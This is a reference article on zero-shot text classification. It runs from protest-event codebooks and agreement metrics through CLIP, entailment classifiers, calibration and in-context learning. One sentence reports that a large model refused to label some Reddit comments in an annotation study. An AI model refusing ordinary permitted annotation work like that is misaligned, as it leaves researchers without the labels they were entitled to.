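# From labelled examples to natural-language instructions: zero-shot classification and language models as annotators

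## What fixes the meaning of a category: examples, codebooks and prompts

Text classification is the sorting of texts into predefined categories, such as spam and ordinary mail or praise and complaint. The category assigned to a text is its label. For a long time, the usual way to automate this was to have people label texts by hand, often thousands of them, and fit a program, called a classifier, to the results. Researchers can now instead use a large language model (LLM), a program trained on vast amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. The researcher gives the model a prompt, made up of an instruction and the text to be classified, and the model generates a label. A model used this way in place of a person is called an LLM annotator. Törnberg (2024), in *Best Practices for Text Annotation with Large Language Models*, observes that such prompts remove the need to train on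 large sets of hand-labelled data.

Either way, something has to settle what the category includes. Political scientists, for example, often classify newspaper reports by whether they describe a protest. The label name, "protest", is familiar, but it does not settle whether a strike, a riot or a lone prisoner's hunger strike counts. That depends on the category boundary, the line between cases that belong and cases that do not, and published definitions of protest draw it in different places.

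### From codebook to classifier

The Global Contentious Politics Database (GLOCON), a record of protests in India, China, South Africa, Argentina and Brazil, used the older method of learning from labelled examples, and its makers documented each step.

A codebook is the document that holds a project's label names, definitions, exclusions and examples. *Global Contentious Politics Database (GLOCON) Annotation Manuals* (Duruşan, Hürriyetoğlu and colleagues, 2022) defines a protest event as politically motivated collective action outside the official channels of political participation. At least one participant or organiser must be a non-state actor, the event must have happened already or be under way, and the report must give a location, unless the event by nature has none, as with a product boycott. The manual also gives long lists of cases, which include election rallies and bomb threats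 but exclude canvassing and bomb hoaxes.

For *Cross-context News Corpus for Protest Events related Knowledge Base Construction*, Hürriyetoğlu, Yörük and colleagues (2020) employed master's and doctoral students in the social and political sciences. An expert on the politics of the country in question instructed them beforehand. Two students labelled every article, and a supervisor settled their disagreements. The supervisor also rechecked a tenth of the labels on which the pair had agreed, and found about 2% of those wrong. The team also trained classifiers on part of the labels and rechecked the human labels that differed from the predictions. These steps led them to correct around 10% of the annotations. Such a process produces reference labels, often called gold labels, which are the human labels against which researchers score all others. The corpus has more than 10,000 articles labelled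 this way.

Hürriyetoğlu and colleagues then trained a classifier by fine-tuning BERT, an earlier and much smaller language model than today's LLMs. In fine-tuning, the model takes an article as input and computes a probability for each label. The training procedure compares these probabilities with the reference label and adjusts the model's weights slightly to reduce the difference, then repeats this with the other articles.

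In this last step, the classifier receives only pairs of article and label, so a rule in the codebook can affect it only through articles that happen to illustrate the rule. For example, the codebook excludes protests that people have announced but not yet held. Hürriyetoğlu and colleagues estimate that planned protests and threats of protest make up less than 0.5% of articles in a random sample. The classifier therefore had only a handful of cases from which to infer a rule that a student on the project could read in one sentence, and it may not have inferred the rule at all.

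### From codebook to prompt

The newer approach gives the model the written rule. Halterman and Keith (2024), in *Codebook LLMs*, do this with a codebook on political violence in Pakistan, without changing the model's weights. Their prompt begins with a short instruction to sort news stories, followed by an entry for each of twelve categories. The entry for "riot" has a one-sentence definition (a violent clash between sizeable groups, or a crowd that turns violent), a clarification that neither group may be a state force, a note on what the category excludes, and two sample reports, one that fits and one that does not. The prompt ends with the news story and a reminder to answer with a label name only. A simple script then takes the first valid label name in the model's output.

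Many prompts are far shorter. *What is a protest anyway?* (Halterman and Keith, 2025) orders prompts by how much definition they contain. The most minimal prompt gives only the label name, as in "Classify as protest: yes/no". A dictionary entry gives the general sense of the word. A stipulative definition, which most social science needs, sets the meaning for one project, for instance by requiring at least three participants and no violence on their part.

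Classification is zero-shot when the prompt names or describes the category but contains no labelled examples of the task. A labelled example in the prompt is a demonstration, and a prompt with a few demonstrations is few-shot. In practice, usage is looser. *Codebook LLMs*, for example, counts the Pakistan prompt as zero-shot even though it includes sample reports.

This route needs less human labelling, but still some. In the procedure that Törnberg recommends, people and the model label the same small set of texts. The researchers then study the disagreements, revise the codebook, the prompt or both, and repeat the process until the labels are good enough. Finally, they test the prompt on texts they did not use for the revisions. This can still save a great deal of time and money. Halterman and Keith imagine one analyst who spends a year getting a grant, six months on the codebook and six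 more on human labels, and another who spends two weeks writing a definition, one day labelling and $10 on model fees. One widely used codebook for political events really did take about six months.

Annotators in a pilot round ask questions such as whether labour strikes count and how many people must be present. Halterman and Keith argue that such questions used to force analysts to write precise definitions, and that analysts who use an LLM no longer face this pressure because the model produces a plausible label even when nobody has defined the category properly.

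### Why examples alone do not determine a category

Even a large set of examples may not define a category. Here are five invented training examples and two new reports, with the labels that two rules would assign. Under the demand rule, a report describes a protest if someone goes outside official channels to press a demand or grievance on an authority. Under the crowd rule, a report describes a protest if a crowd gathers in a public place.

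| Report | Training label | Demand rule | Crowd rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two thousand teachers marched to the ministry to demand unpaid wages. | protest | protest | protest |
| Farmers filled the square outside parliament and called for an end to the seed tax. | protest | protest | protest |
| Several hundred students rallied at the city gate against higher fees. | protest | protest | protest |
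| The finance minister presented the budget on Tuesday. | no protest | no protest | no protest |
| A bakery on Mill Street reopened after repairs. | no protest | no protest | no protest |
| Forty thousand fans filled the avenue to celebrate the cup win. | none | no protest | protest |
| An activist in prison went on hunger strike over abuses by the security forces. | none | protest | no protest |

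Both rules fit all five training labels, but they give opposite answers on both new reports. The hunger strike is modelled on the running example in *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough* (2026), a 24-hour fast by an Algerian human rights activist, which has the reference label PROTEST. A classifier that had learned the crowd rule would mislabel the fast.

Suppose that only four yes-or-no features of a report could matter: a crowd, a demand, violence and the presence of police. They combine into 16 kinds of report. A rule labels each kind "protest" or "no protest", so there are 2^16, or 65,536, possible rules. The five examples cover only two kinds (crowd and demand without violence or police, and none of the four). The other 14 could take either label, so 2^14, or 16,384, rules fit the examples perfectly. More examples reduce this number only if they cover a new kind. A thousand more marches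 of the kind already covered would leave it unchanged, while one labelled football celebration, with a crowd but no demand, would halve it.

Most of those rules are absurd, and a sensible learner would avoid them because of its own biases, even though the examples do not exclude them. *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (2023) reports an experiment on such biases in GPT-3 models, using demonstrations in which two features predicted the label equally well. The models were strongly biased towards some features, for example the sentiment of a text over its punctuation. Adding an instruction could change which feature a model used, though a strong bias was hard to overcome.

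An instruction is still the natural remedy when examples leave a category's meaning unclear. *Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models* (2022) describes an experiment in which people and models saw one example of each of two classes and then classified a third text. Either of two features could explain the difference between the examples, so only the accompanying instruction could identify the feature that mattered.

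### Four uncertainties about a category

A written rule therefore deals with one problem that examples leave open, but other problems remain, and they are easy to confuse with one another. The classification below is this reference's own.

1. Which rule do the examples illustrate?
2. What do the words of the rule mean?
3. Which label goes to a case that the rule does not mention?
4. Whose reading counts when people differ?

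The football crowd example raises the question of which rule the examples illustrate. One sentence stating the demand rule answers it, provided that the model's labels follow that sentence. Definition adherence is how often the labels follow the definition when it conflicts with other cues, such as the everyday sense of the label name. When adherence is low, the uncertainty about the rule remains but is harder to notice, because the prompt appears to have settled it.

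Written definitions can also be interpreted differently. The Pakistan codebook uses the term "sizeable" groups, and two people can accept that rule but disagree about whether it covers a clash between a group of eight men and a group of ten. Duruşan and colleagues give a subtler example. They want annotators to mark concrete events and not general background, and they compare a statement that a city was a hotbed of riots until the start of the decade with a statement that it was one during the last months of 2009. They judge that only the second is likely to refer to particular riots, but concede that the difference is hard to define comprehensively.

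With an unmentioned case there is no word to interpret. A codebook may define protest at length and never touch on online campaigns. The GLOCON students had instructions to take any type of protest missing from the manual to a supervisor or country expert. An LLM annotator ordinarily has no such arrangement, and a label comes back regardless. (The line between a vague word and a missing rule is not perfectly sharp: one could say that "public place" covers a website, or that the drafters never thought of websites.)

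Researchers disagree about whether careful coders applying a complete rule can legitimately choose different labels. Halterman and Keith restrict their argument to tasks in which a fully specified codebook yields one correct label per document. In those tasks, every wrong label comes from either an incomplete definition or a mistake in applying it. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, hold that some texts have no single correct label, because two careful coders can read the same passage differently without either making an error. A supervisor can still give such a passage a reference label, but the ruling does not show that the overruled coder misread it.

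The two positions are closer in practice than they sound. Nakamura and colleagues also found that clarifying an underspecified codebook raised agreement among people, so some apparent differences in interpretation come from gaps in the rule. Researchers can find out how much of the disagreement in a given project comes from such gaps by rewriting the rule and labelling again.

### Precision, recall, F1 and alpha

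The percentage of texts on which two sets of labels agree is the obvious measure of agreement, but it misleads when a category is rare. If two coders, Ana and Boris, read the same 100 reports and each mark five as protests, with only two in common, their labels still agree on 94% of the reports.

| | Boris: protest | Boris: no protest |
|---|---|---|
| **Ana: protest** | 2 | 3 |
| **Ana: no protest** | 3 | 92 |

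They agree on 94 reports out of 100. Yet most of what either of them called a protest, the other did not.

If Ana's labels are the reference, precision is the share of the texts Boris marked as protests that Ana also marked as protests, which is 2 of 5, or 0.4. Recall is the share of Ana's protests that Boris found, again 2 of 5. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which here is also 0.4. The harmonic mean is low if either part is low, so marking every text as a protest would not produce a good F1. A program that always answered "no protest" would agree with Ana on 95 reports, one more than Boris, but its recall would be zero. Törnberg warns against relying on accuracy, the share of correct labels, for this reason.

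Researchers often report macro F1, the plain average of the F1 scores for each category. For Boris it is about 0.68, because the easy "no protest" category scores 0.97 and raises the average. Macro F1 can therefore be respectable even when results are poor on the category the study is about.

F1 requires that one set of labels serve as the reference. Krippendorff's alpha has no such requirement and treats the coders as interchangeable. As Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, defines it,

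α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance).

Ana and Boris disagree on 6 reports in 100, so observed disagreement is 0.06. Chance disagreement is the probability that two labels drawn at random from their pooled 200 labels differ. Of those labels, 10 are "protest" and 190 are "no protest", so the probability is 2 × 10 × 190 ÷ (200 × 199), or about 0.095. Alpha is then 1 − 0.06 ÷ 0.095, or about 0.37, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance-level agreement. Social scientists commonly require at least 0.8 and treat results between 0.667 and 0.8 as tentative, so these labels would fall short of both thresholds.

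The same 94% agreement gives a higher alpha when protests are more common. If Ana and Boris had each marked 50 reports as protests, with 47 in common, they would still have disagreed on six, but alpha would have been 0.88. The rarity of protests in the example is realistic. Hürriyetoğlu and colleagues found that only around 5% of articles in random samples of news from one country reported a protest.

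Hürriyetoğlu and colleagues' student coders reached an average alpha above 0.75 on whole articles and above 0.65 on single sentences, using one manual for all three countries. The BERT classifier, trained only on Indian news, had a macro F1 of 0.89 on unseen Indian articles, 0.85 on South African ones and 0.82 on Chinese ones. Hürriyetoğlu and colleagues attribute the drop to differences between the training and test articles. Such a drop is to be expected when a classifier is trained on Indian examples and not given the rule behind them.

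Neither alpha nor F1 measures whether the labels follow the definition as intended. Two coders who misunderstand a definition in the same way have an alpha of 1, and a model trained or prompted to match their labels can also have an F1 of 1.

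## Classifying from the name or description of a class

The GLOCON classifier did not use the word "protest". As Yin, Hay and Roth (2019) point out in *Benchmarking Zero-shot Text Classification*, supervised training usually replaces label names with numbers, so labelling the articles 1 and 0 would have made no difference. A person who has never seen labelled examples can still sort posts into "baseball" and "politics" because they know what those words mean.

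Researchers have built classifiers that similarly work from a class's name, with no labelled examples of the task. The three methods below predate LLM prompting, but newer versions of all three are still in use.

### Dataless classification

In *Importance of Semantic Representation*, Chang, Ratinov and colleagues (2008) describe a method they call dataless classification. It turns the document and each label name into vectors, lists of numbers that work like coordinates, and picks the label whose vector is nearest to the document's.

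The coordinates come from Wikipedia. Explicit Semantic Analysis, the technique they use, treats every Wikipedia article as one concept and gives it one coordinate. For each word in a text, the program finds the articles that contain the word and raises their coordinates, with more weight for words that are frequent in the text but rare elsewhere. A post about home runs and the label name "baseball" can therefore end up close together even if the post never contains the word "baseball". If φ(t) is the vector for a text t, the label for document d is

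the i that minimises ‖φ(lᵢ) − φ(d)‖,

where l₁, l₂ and so on are the label names.

Chang and colleagues tested this on easy two-way choices, such as motorcycles versus Microsoft Windows. Average accuracy was 85.29% on newsgroup posts and 88.62% on questions from Yahoo! Answers, compared with 71.71% and 84.34% for a simple supervised classifier trained on ten labelled examples. With 100 examples, the classifier was more accurate than the label names alone, but Chang and colleagues matched it by using the names to sort unlabelled documents and then training on the confident results. Song and Roth (2014) later reported in *On Dataless Hierarchical Text Classification* that a similar procedure was competitive with training on thousands of labelled examples.

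Why should a bare name be good enough? Chang and colleagues give a short argument. Suppose each category has an ideal vector wᵢ, and every document in the category is closer to wᵢ than to any other category's ideal vector by a margin of at least γ. Suppose also that each label name lies within a distance η of its ideal vector. Using the name in place of wᵢ can add at most η to the distance from the right category and take at most η off the distance from a wrong one, so

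‖φ(d) − φ(lᵢ)‖ ≤ ‖φ(d) − φ(lⱼ)‖ − γ + 2η.

The classifier still picks the right label if η is less than half of γ. Motorcycles and Windows are far apart, so a rough name is enough. The guarantee no longer holds if two categories are too close together (small γ) or if a project uses a familiar name in an unusual sense (large η). Chang and colleagues suspect the second problem in many hard cases, where a category has a "very specific definition" that differs from what Wikipedia conveys. Most codebooks contain such definitions.

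Even in 2008, the class names needed some editing. Chang and colleagues expanded "mac" to "macintosh apple" and "forsale" to "sale discount" before they ran the classifier.

### Classification as entailment

Closeness of subject matter is a poor guide to some categories. Yin and colleagues used a collection in which the text "when my brother was very late in arriving home from work" has the reference label "fear". A reader has to infer the emotion, because the text isn't about fear in the way that a post about home runs is about baseball.

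Yin and colleagues therefore recast classification as textual entailment, the task of deciding whether one text (the premise) implies another (the hypothesis). Large collections of premise and hypothesis pairs already existed, and they trained BERT on three of them. To classify a new text, the program inserts each label name into a stock sentence: "this text is about sports", "this text expresses anger" or "the people there need shelter". The model reads the text together with one such hypothesis hᵢ and outputs the probability that the text implies it. For a task with one label per text, the result is

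the i that maximises P(entailment | d, hᵢ).

If the model predicts that the text implies none of the hypotheses, the program can return "none". The nearest-vector method cannot do this, because some label is always nearest.

| | Topic (accuracy, %) | Emotion (weighted F1, %) | Situation (weighted F1, %) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit Semantic Analysis | 28.6 | 8.0 | 26.0 |
| Entailment, three models combined | 45.7 | 25.2 | 38.0 |

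In these tests by Yin and colleagues, the combined entailment models beat Explicit Semantic Analysis on all three tasks, although the scores were low. A classifier trained on Wikipedia's article categories did better on topics, scoring 52.1% where guessing among the ten topics would give about 10%, but it did worse on the other two tasks.

Yin and colleagues also tried replacing the class names in the hypothesis with their definitions from WordNet, an electronic dictionary that lists each sense of a word separately. "Sports", for example, became "an active diversion requiring physical exertion and competition". This lowered topic accuracy from 48.4% to 26.0%. Using the name and definition together helped on emotions but slightly lowered the score on topics.

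### CLIP and the captions of photographs

*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) brought the approach to images with CLIP. CLIP has two neural networks, one that turns images into vectors and one that does the same for text. Radford and colleagues trained them on 400 million images from the internet, each with its accompanying text. Each training step used 32,768 of these pairs and adjusted the networks to raise the cosine similarity between each image's vector and the vector of its own text, and to lower it for the other texts. Cosine similarity depends on the angle between two vectors and is 1 when they point the same way.

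To classify a photograph, the user writes a caption for each class, such as "a photo of a dog". The text network turns the captions into vectors w₁, w₂ and so on, and the image network turns the photograph into a vector x. A softmax then converts the similarities into probabilities:

p(i | x) = exp(sim(x, wᵢ)/τ) ÷ Σⱼ exp(sim(x, wⱼ)/τ).

The temperature τ is learned in training, and a small τ magnifies small differences in similarity. Suppose a photograph has a similarity of 0.28 to the dog caption and 0.25 to the cat caption, and τ is 0.01, the lowest value that Radford and colleagues allowed. The dog caption is then e³ (about 20) times as probable as the cat caption, so its probability is about 0.95. The probabilities always sum to 1 over the listed classes, so with the same two captions, even a photograph of a teapot would be classified as some mixture of dog and cat.

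CLIP reached 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard benchmark with 1,000 classes of photographs, matching an earlier network that had learned from ImageNet's 1.28 million labelled images. Across 20 datasets, CLIP did about as well on average with class names as a simple classifier did with the same image vectors and four labelled images per class. Radford and colleagues suspect that labelled images have the same problem as the five protest reports, because a single picture fits many visual concepts, while a name specifies the right one.

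However, the usefulness of a class name varied greatly between datasets. By one estimate, it was as useful as 184 labelled images per class on one dataset, but less useful than one image per class on flower species and one set of satellite images. CLIP was also weak at counting objects and judging the distance to the nearest car.

### When the name is the whole definition

In their basic form, all three methods use only the label name, perhaps within a stock phrase. The name's associations in the training data or Wikipedia determine what the category covers.

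ImageNet has two classes called "crane", one for the bird and one for the machine. Their captions are identical, so their vectors are too, and every photograph gets the same score for both classes, however good the image network is. Ogezi, Hauer and Kondrak (2023) report baseline accuracies of 46% for the bird and 0% for the machine in *Semantically-Prompted Language Models Improve Visual Descriptions*. A program that settled every tie in favour of the bird would produce this pattern.

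A class name can be ambiguous even when no other class shares it. In a dataset of pets, "boxer" means a dog, but the name alone gives CLIP's text network no way to rule out the athlete. *On zero-shot recognition of generic objects* (2019) found that half of ImageNet's word labels also stood for some other concept in WordNet.

A class name can also fail when it isn't ambiguous. "Tusker" is a correct name for an elephant with tusks, but *Improving Zero-shot Generalization and Robustness of Multi-modal Models* (2022) found that models can label such images "Asian elephant", a name that includes the broader term. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024) reports that an open-source version of CLIP recognised 100% of the images in the "canoe" class when the caption called them kayaks. ImageNet has no kayak class, and the most likely explanation is that the people who assembled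 the "canoe" class drew its boundary differently from the people who write captions. A project with its own definition of "protest" faces the same difficulty, even though the word doesn't seem ambiguous.

### Templates and longer descriptions

Some of these problems have simple remedies. On ImageNet, Radford and colleagues raised accuracy by 1.3 percentage points by writing "a photo of a dog" instead of "dog", probably because the texts in CLIP's training data were usually whole sentences. Averaging the vectors from 80 templates, such as "a photo of a big dog" and "a photo of a small dog", added another 3.5 points. Together, templates and averaging raised accuracy by an average of almost 5 points across 36 datasets. A template can also supply context, as in "a photo of a boxer, a type of pet".

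A shared template cannot separate the two cranes because it adds the same words to both. Ogezi and colleagues specified which crane was which by linking each class to its sense in WordNet. They gave the WordNet entry to a language model, asked it to describe what the thing looks like, and used the descriptions as captions. Accuracy rose to 78% for the bird and 76% for the machine. For classes that look alike, they asked for a description of one but not the other, such as an alligator but not a crocodile. Average accuracy on those two rose from 36% to 68%.

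The improvement was smaller across all of ImageNet. The same version of CLIP scored 72.4% with one template, 76.2% with 80 templates and some clarified names, and 78.5% with Ogezi and colleagues' descriptions.

Ogezi and colleagues' other results suggest that more definition is not always better. With a single caption per class, accuracy was 71.0% when the caption was the name in a template, 72.3% when it described the class's appearance and only 44.7% when it was the WordNet definition. WordNet defines a brambling as a "Eurasian finch", which is correct but almost no help in recognising one. The generated description is of a small brown bird with a black head and a white patch on its chest.

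Dictionary definitions did worse than names both for CLIP and for Yin and colleagues' entailment models. Codebook definitions are harder still to classify from, because they often consist of conditions, such as a minimum number of participants. *Iterative Definition Refinement for Zero-Shot Classification via LLM-Based Semantic Prototype Optimization* (2026) describes a current web page classifier that turns each definition into a single vector, a "semantic prototype", and picks the class whose prototype is most similar to the page. This classifier does not check the conditions one by one, so a report that meets all but one can still be very close to the prototype.

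### Current classifiers against prompted language models

Most of the figures above come from models that are several years old. The broadest recent comparison for text is by Aarab (2026), in *BTZSC*, who tested 38 models on 22 English datasets without giving them labelled examples. The prompted LLMs received the text and a numbered list of label descriptions, as in a multiple-choice exam. Aarab also included rerankers, models that search engines use to score how relevant a document is to a query. Here the text served as the query and the label descriptions as the documents. These are the macro F1 scores of the best model of each type:

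| Type of classifier | Topic | Sentiment | Intent | Emotion | All datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| Embedding (nearest vector) | 0.54 | 0.85 | 0.59 | 0.37 | 0.62 |
| Prompted LLM | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.67 |
| Reranker | 0.66 | 0.92 | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.72 |

The LLM's lead over the two older methods comes entirely from the topic datasets, a group that also includes toxic comments and a 56-category scheme for party manifestos. The best entailment model scored higher than the LLM on sentiment. The winning reranker is itself built on an 8-billion-parameter language model, so its success suggests that scoring each label description against the text is still a good way to use a language model, rather than that the older methods are better than LLMs.

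Aarab left out models above 12 billion parameters because he was interested in classifiers that are fast and cheap to run. The table therefore contains no large commercial LLM and probably understates what prompting can achieve. Scores for embedding models levelled off at about 0.60 to 0.62 as the models grew, while those for LLMs rose steeply between 3 and 8 billion parameters. Results also differed so much between datasets that a gap of 0.05 in the average is a poor guide to which model will do better on any one project.

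In *Political DEBATE*, Burnham, Kahn and colleagues (2024) claimed that their entailment models, specialised for political text, equalled or beat the best LLMs of the time at a tiny fraction of the cost. Aarab's results do not refute this claim, because he tested general-purpose entailment models, but they do show that these models have fallen behind.

Computing time is still a reason to choose the older methods. An embedding classifier computes the label vectors once and stores them, so each new text needs only one run of the model. An entailment classifier needs one run per label, or 77 runs per message for the banking dataset in Aarab's collection. *SCX Router* (2026) lists the drawbacks of the alternatives: embeddings allow little interaction between the words of the text and those of the label, and prompted models are slower and vary in the format of their answers.

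A larger LLM does not always give better labels. In *Long Live Fine-Tuning*, Lee, Tian and colleagues (2026) had models sort 900 Reddit comments on false claims into those that spread the claim, those that corrected it and the rest. The best zero-shot result was a macro F1 of 0.50, from Claude Haiku 4.5. The larger Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.42 with generic label names and refused to label some comments. Lee and colleagues still recommend BART-MNLI, an early entailment model, as the most efficient choice for people without labelled data. The wording of the labels made a bigger difference on one of the three claims, where replacing generic labels with topic-specific ones raised macro F1 from 0.31 to 0.54. The other topics did not show the same gain.

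In the tests available, CLIP's descendants still classify images more accurately than LLMs that accept images. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) compared the two on 31,250 ImageNet photographs. SigLIP 2, a newer model of the CLIP type, scored 84.1%, against 76.4% for GPT-4o and 68.7% for the open model Qwen3-VL. Many of ImageNet's reference labels are wrong or incomplete, and after people relabelled the photographs for the study, the scores rose to 87.1%, 82.4% and 76.7%. This narrowed the gap between SigLIP 2 and GPT-4o from nearly 8 points to under 5. GPT-4o was already an old model by then, but technical problems with access to the newer GPT-5 prevented a reliable test of it.

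## Classifying from instructions and a few examples in a prompt

Entailment models and CLIP score every class on a list. A generative language model instead computes a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next in a text, so researchers need a way to turn these probabilities into a label.

### How a language model returns a label

The early method ends the prompt just before the label and compares the probabilities the model gives to the label words. *Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) used it with GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020. The prompts contained a few labelled film reviews, such as "Subpar acting" followed by "Sentiment: Negative", and then an unlabelled review followed by "Sentiment:". Suppose GPT-3 gives "Positive" a probability of 0.30 and "Negative" 0.20, with the other half spread over the rest of its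 vocabulary. The program ignores the other words, rescales the two probabilities to 0.6 and 0.4 so that they add up to 1, and labels the review "Positive".

Many label names have more than one token. *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?* (2026), which still uses label scoring, adds up the logarithms of the token probabilities:

log P(label | prompt) = Σₜ log P(tokenₜ | prompt, earlier tokens of the label).

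This is the same as multiplying the probabilities. If "no" has a probability of 0.5 and "protest" has a probability of 0.8 after "no", the label "no protest" scores 0.4. An extra token can never raise the score, so the method tends to favour short label names.

Users of current models more often let the model write out its answer and use a script to match it to a class. This is simpler, but as *Large Language Models for Biomedical Article Classification* (2026) points out, a written label comes without a probability, so the researcher cannot adjust the threshold, for example by accepting "protest" only when its probability is above 0.8.

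Label scoring also became less reliable when models were trained for conversation. Such a model may begin its answer with "Based on the report", which makes the probabilities of the first token a poor guide to the label that follows. *My Answer is C* (2024) found that these models' first-token probabilities did not match their written answers. *Look at the Text* (2024) tested models on altered versions of multiple-choice questions and found that written answers were more robust than first-token probabilities, except in one model whose first tokens and written answers agreed.

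Models can still write answers in the wrong format. In *LLMs as Data Annotators*, Ul Haq, Rigoni and Sperduti (2025) had models tag names and other entities in sentences. The researchers used an OpenAI feature that forces the output into a set structure, and report that Qwen and Llama models remained inconsistent despite similar features.

Many prompts ask for reasoning before the label. The model computes each token from all the text before it, so the written reasoning becomes part of the input for the label. Nakamura and colleagues used prompts that give each category rules of at most ten words for "yes", "no" and "tricky" cases and instruct the model to reason from the definition. *LLM Reasoning Predicts When Models Are Right* (2026) cites earlier work in which such reasoning improved the detection of students' self-regulated learning, which a coder has to infer from what students say.

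### Correcting a bias towards some labels

In label scoring, the model also favours some label words regardless of the text being classified. Zhao and colleagues gave the smallest GPT-3 model they tested the same four labelled reviews in different orders, and its accuracy ranged from 54.3% to 93.4%.

They traced much of this to three biases. GPT-3 favoured labels frequent among the demonstrations, and favoured labels near the end of the prompt even more. When three positive reviews came before one negative review, it labelled nearly 90% of new reviews negative. It also favoured words that are common in ordinary text. In a balanced collection of encyclopedia entries, it predicted "book" 11 times as often as "artist".

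To measure GPT-3's bias toward one label, Zhao and colleagues replaced the text to be classified with a content-free input such as "N/A" and kept the rest of the prompt the same. An unbiased model would assign "Positive" and "Negative" a probability of 50% each. With one pair of demonstrations in the prompt, GPT-3 assigned "Positive" 61.8%.

The correction divides each label's probability by its probability for the content-free input. The following numbers are invented:

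| | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|
| Content-free input | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Review | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Review ÷ content-free input | 0.86 | 1.33 |
| Rescaled to add up to 1 | 0.39 | 0.61 |

The label flips from positive to negative because the review made "Positive" less probable than it was with no review, even though "Positive" was still more probable than "Negative". In Zhao and colleagues' notation, the corrected scores are Wp + b, where p holds the label probabilities, W is a diagonal matrix with the inverses of the content-free probabilities, and b is zero. With two labels, this moves the threshold, so the review above would need a "Positive" probability above 0.70, instead of 0.50, to keep that label.

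Zhao and colleagues corrected the model's predictions using its average probabilities on three content-free inputs: "N/A", an empty string and a mask marker. The correction raised average accuracy by up to 30 percentage points and made the results depend less on the choice of demonstrations. It needs no labelled data beyond the demonstrations.

The method assumes that the content-free input is neutral. *Batch Calibration* (2023) gives a case where it isn't. The task was to decide whether a sentence answered a question, and the researchers replaced both with "N/A". The model was biased towards "entailment", probably because the two texts were identical. A correction based on that result would have added a new bias.

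The correction also assumes that labels are equally common, since it gives every label the same score on a blank input. This suits a collection with as many positive reviews as negative ones, but is less suitable for news, where perhaps 5% of articles report a protest. When a service returns only the written label, there are no probabilities to correct, although the bias may still be there.

### What instruction tuning added

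GPT-3 was trained only to continue text, so a user who typed "Does this report describe a protest?" might get an answer or a second question, as in a list of exam questions. Including examples with labels in the prompt helped partly because it made a label the obvious continuation.

*Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following* (2026) explains that in instruction tuning, developers fine-tune a model on pairs of instructions and suitable responses so that it also follows new instructions. Some developers also train it on human feedback. Instruction tuning makes zero-shot prompts more practical, because a researcher can state the task and the possible labels without first building a pattern.

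A model may not follow every instruction, even on a familiar task. *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following* tested small models on familiar tasks with an unusual instruction, and in some cases they still gave the answer that the usual instruction calls for.

### What demonstrations contribute

If a model learned the category from demonstrations as BERT did from labelled articles, wrong labels should greatly reduce its accuracy. Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, tested this on 26 datasets with six language models ranging from 774 million to 175 billion parameters. Each prompt contained 16 demonstrations. They used the correct labels in one condition and drew each label at random from the list of possible labels in another.

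Random labels lowered scores by only 0 to 5 percentage points, with an average of 2.6 points on classification tasks. Prompts with randomly labelled demonstrations still generally scored higher than prompts with none.

To find out why demonstrations helped even without correct labels, Min and colleagues changed other parts of them. When they replaced the texts with sentences from an unrelated source, scores dropped by 3 to 16 points in most of the setups they tried. When they replaced the labels with random English words, scores dropped by 5 to 16 points in models that predicted the label from the text. The demonstrations therefore helped largely by showing the model the possible labels, the kind of text to expect and the format of an answer.

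A year later, *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (Wei, Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reported a result that seems to contradict this. Wei and colleagues reversed the labels in the prompt, so that positive reviews were labelled "negative" and negative reviews "positive". They kept the reference labels for the test texts the same, so a model that followed the demonstrations would score below 50%, while one that kept to the labels' usual meanings would score well above 50%.

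When all the labels in a prompt with 16 demonstrations per class were flipped, the average accuracy of text-davinci-002, a large OpenAI model, fell from 90.3% to 22.5%. The model had evidently learned the reversed labels in most cases. Small models hardly changed their answers. GPT-3's accuracy fell to about chance but no lower, even at its largest size.

These results are compatible because random and flipped labels are wrong in different ways. With two classes, about half of all random labels are correct by chance, so the demonstrations contradict one another and a model can only rely on what "positive" and "negative" usually mean. Flipped labels are consistently wrong, so they illustrate a new rule. In Wei and colleagues' experiment, random labels correspond to the condition in which half of the labels were flipped.

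Suppose, as a toy example, that a model starts with odds of 99 to 1 that "positive" has its usual meaning rather than the reverse, and that each demonstration multiplies the odds by 9 in favour of whichever meaning it fits.

- Sixteen random labels, eight of them correct and eight wrong, cancel out. The odds stay at 99 to 1.
- Sixteen flipped labels divide the odds by 9^16, or nearly two quadrillion, so the reversed meaning wins easily.
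- In a weaker learner, each demonstration might multiply the odds by only 1.1. Sixteen flipped labels would then lower the odds to about 22 to 1, and the usual meaning would still win.

Random labels harm neither learner, but flipped labels change the answers of one of them. The calculation illustrates how the findings can be consistent with each other, but it does not describe what happens inside a language model.

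The choice of models also matters. The largest model Min and colleagues tested was the original GPT-3, which did not follow flipped labels in Wei and colleagues' experiment either. Even so, consistently wrong labels in Min and colleagues' study lowered the classification scores of GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, by nearly 10%, although demonstrations with these labels still gave better scores than no demonstrations.

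Wei and colleagues also measured the effect of instruction tuning by comparing Google's PaLM models with tuned versions of the same models. When they replaced the label names with meaningless words, "foo" and "bar", the smallest tuned model beat its untuned counterpart by 9.6%, so tuning had improved its ability to learn a rule from demonstrations. With flipped labels, however, the tuned models' accuracy never fell below chance, while the untuned models' accuracy fell as low as 31%. Tuning had strengthened the models' reliance on the meaning of the label names even more than their ability to learn from demonstrations. This is convenient for a project that uses "protest" in its everyday sense, but a tuned model may apply that sense even when a project defines the word differently.

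### Newer evidence on demonstration labels

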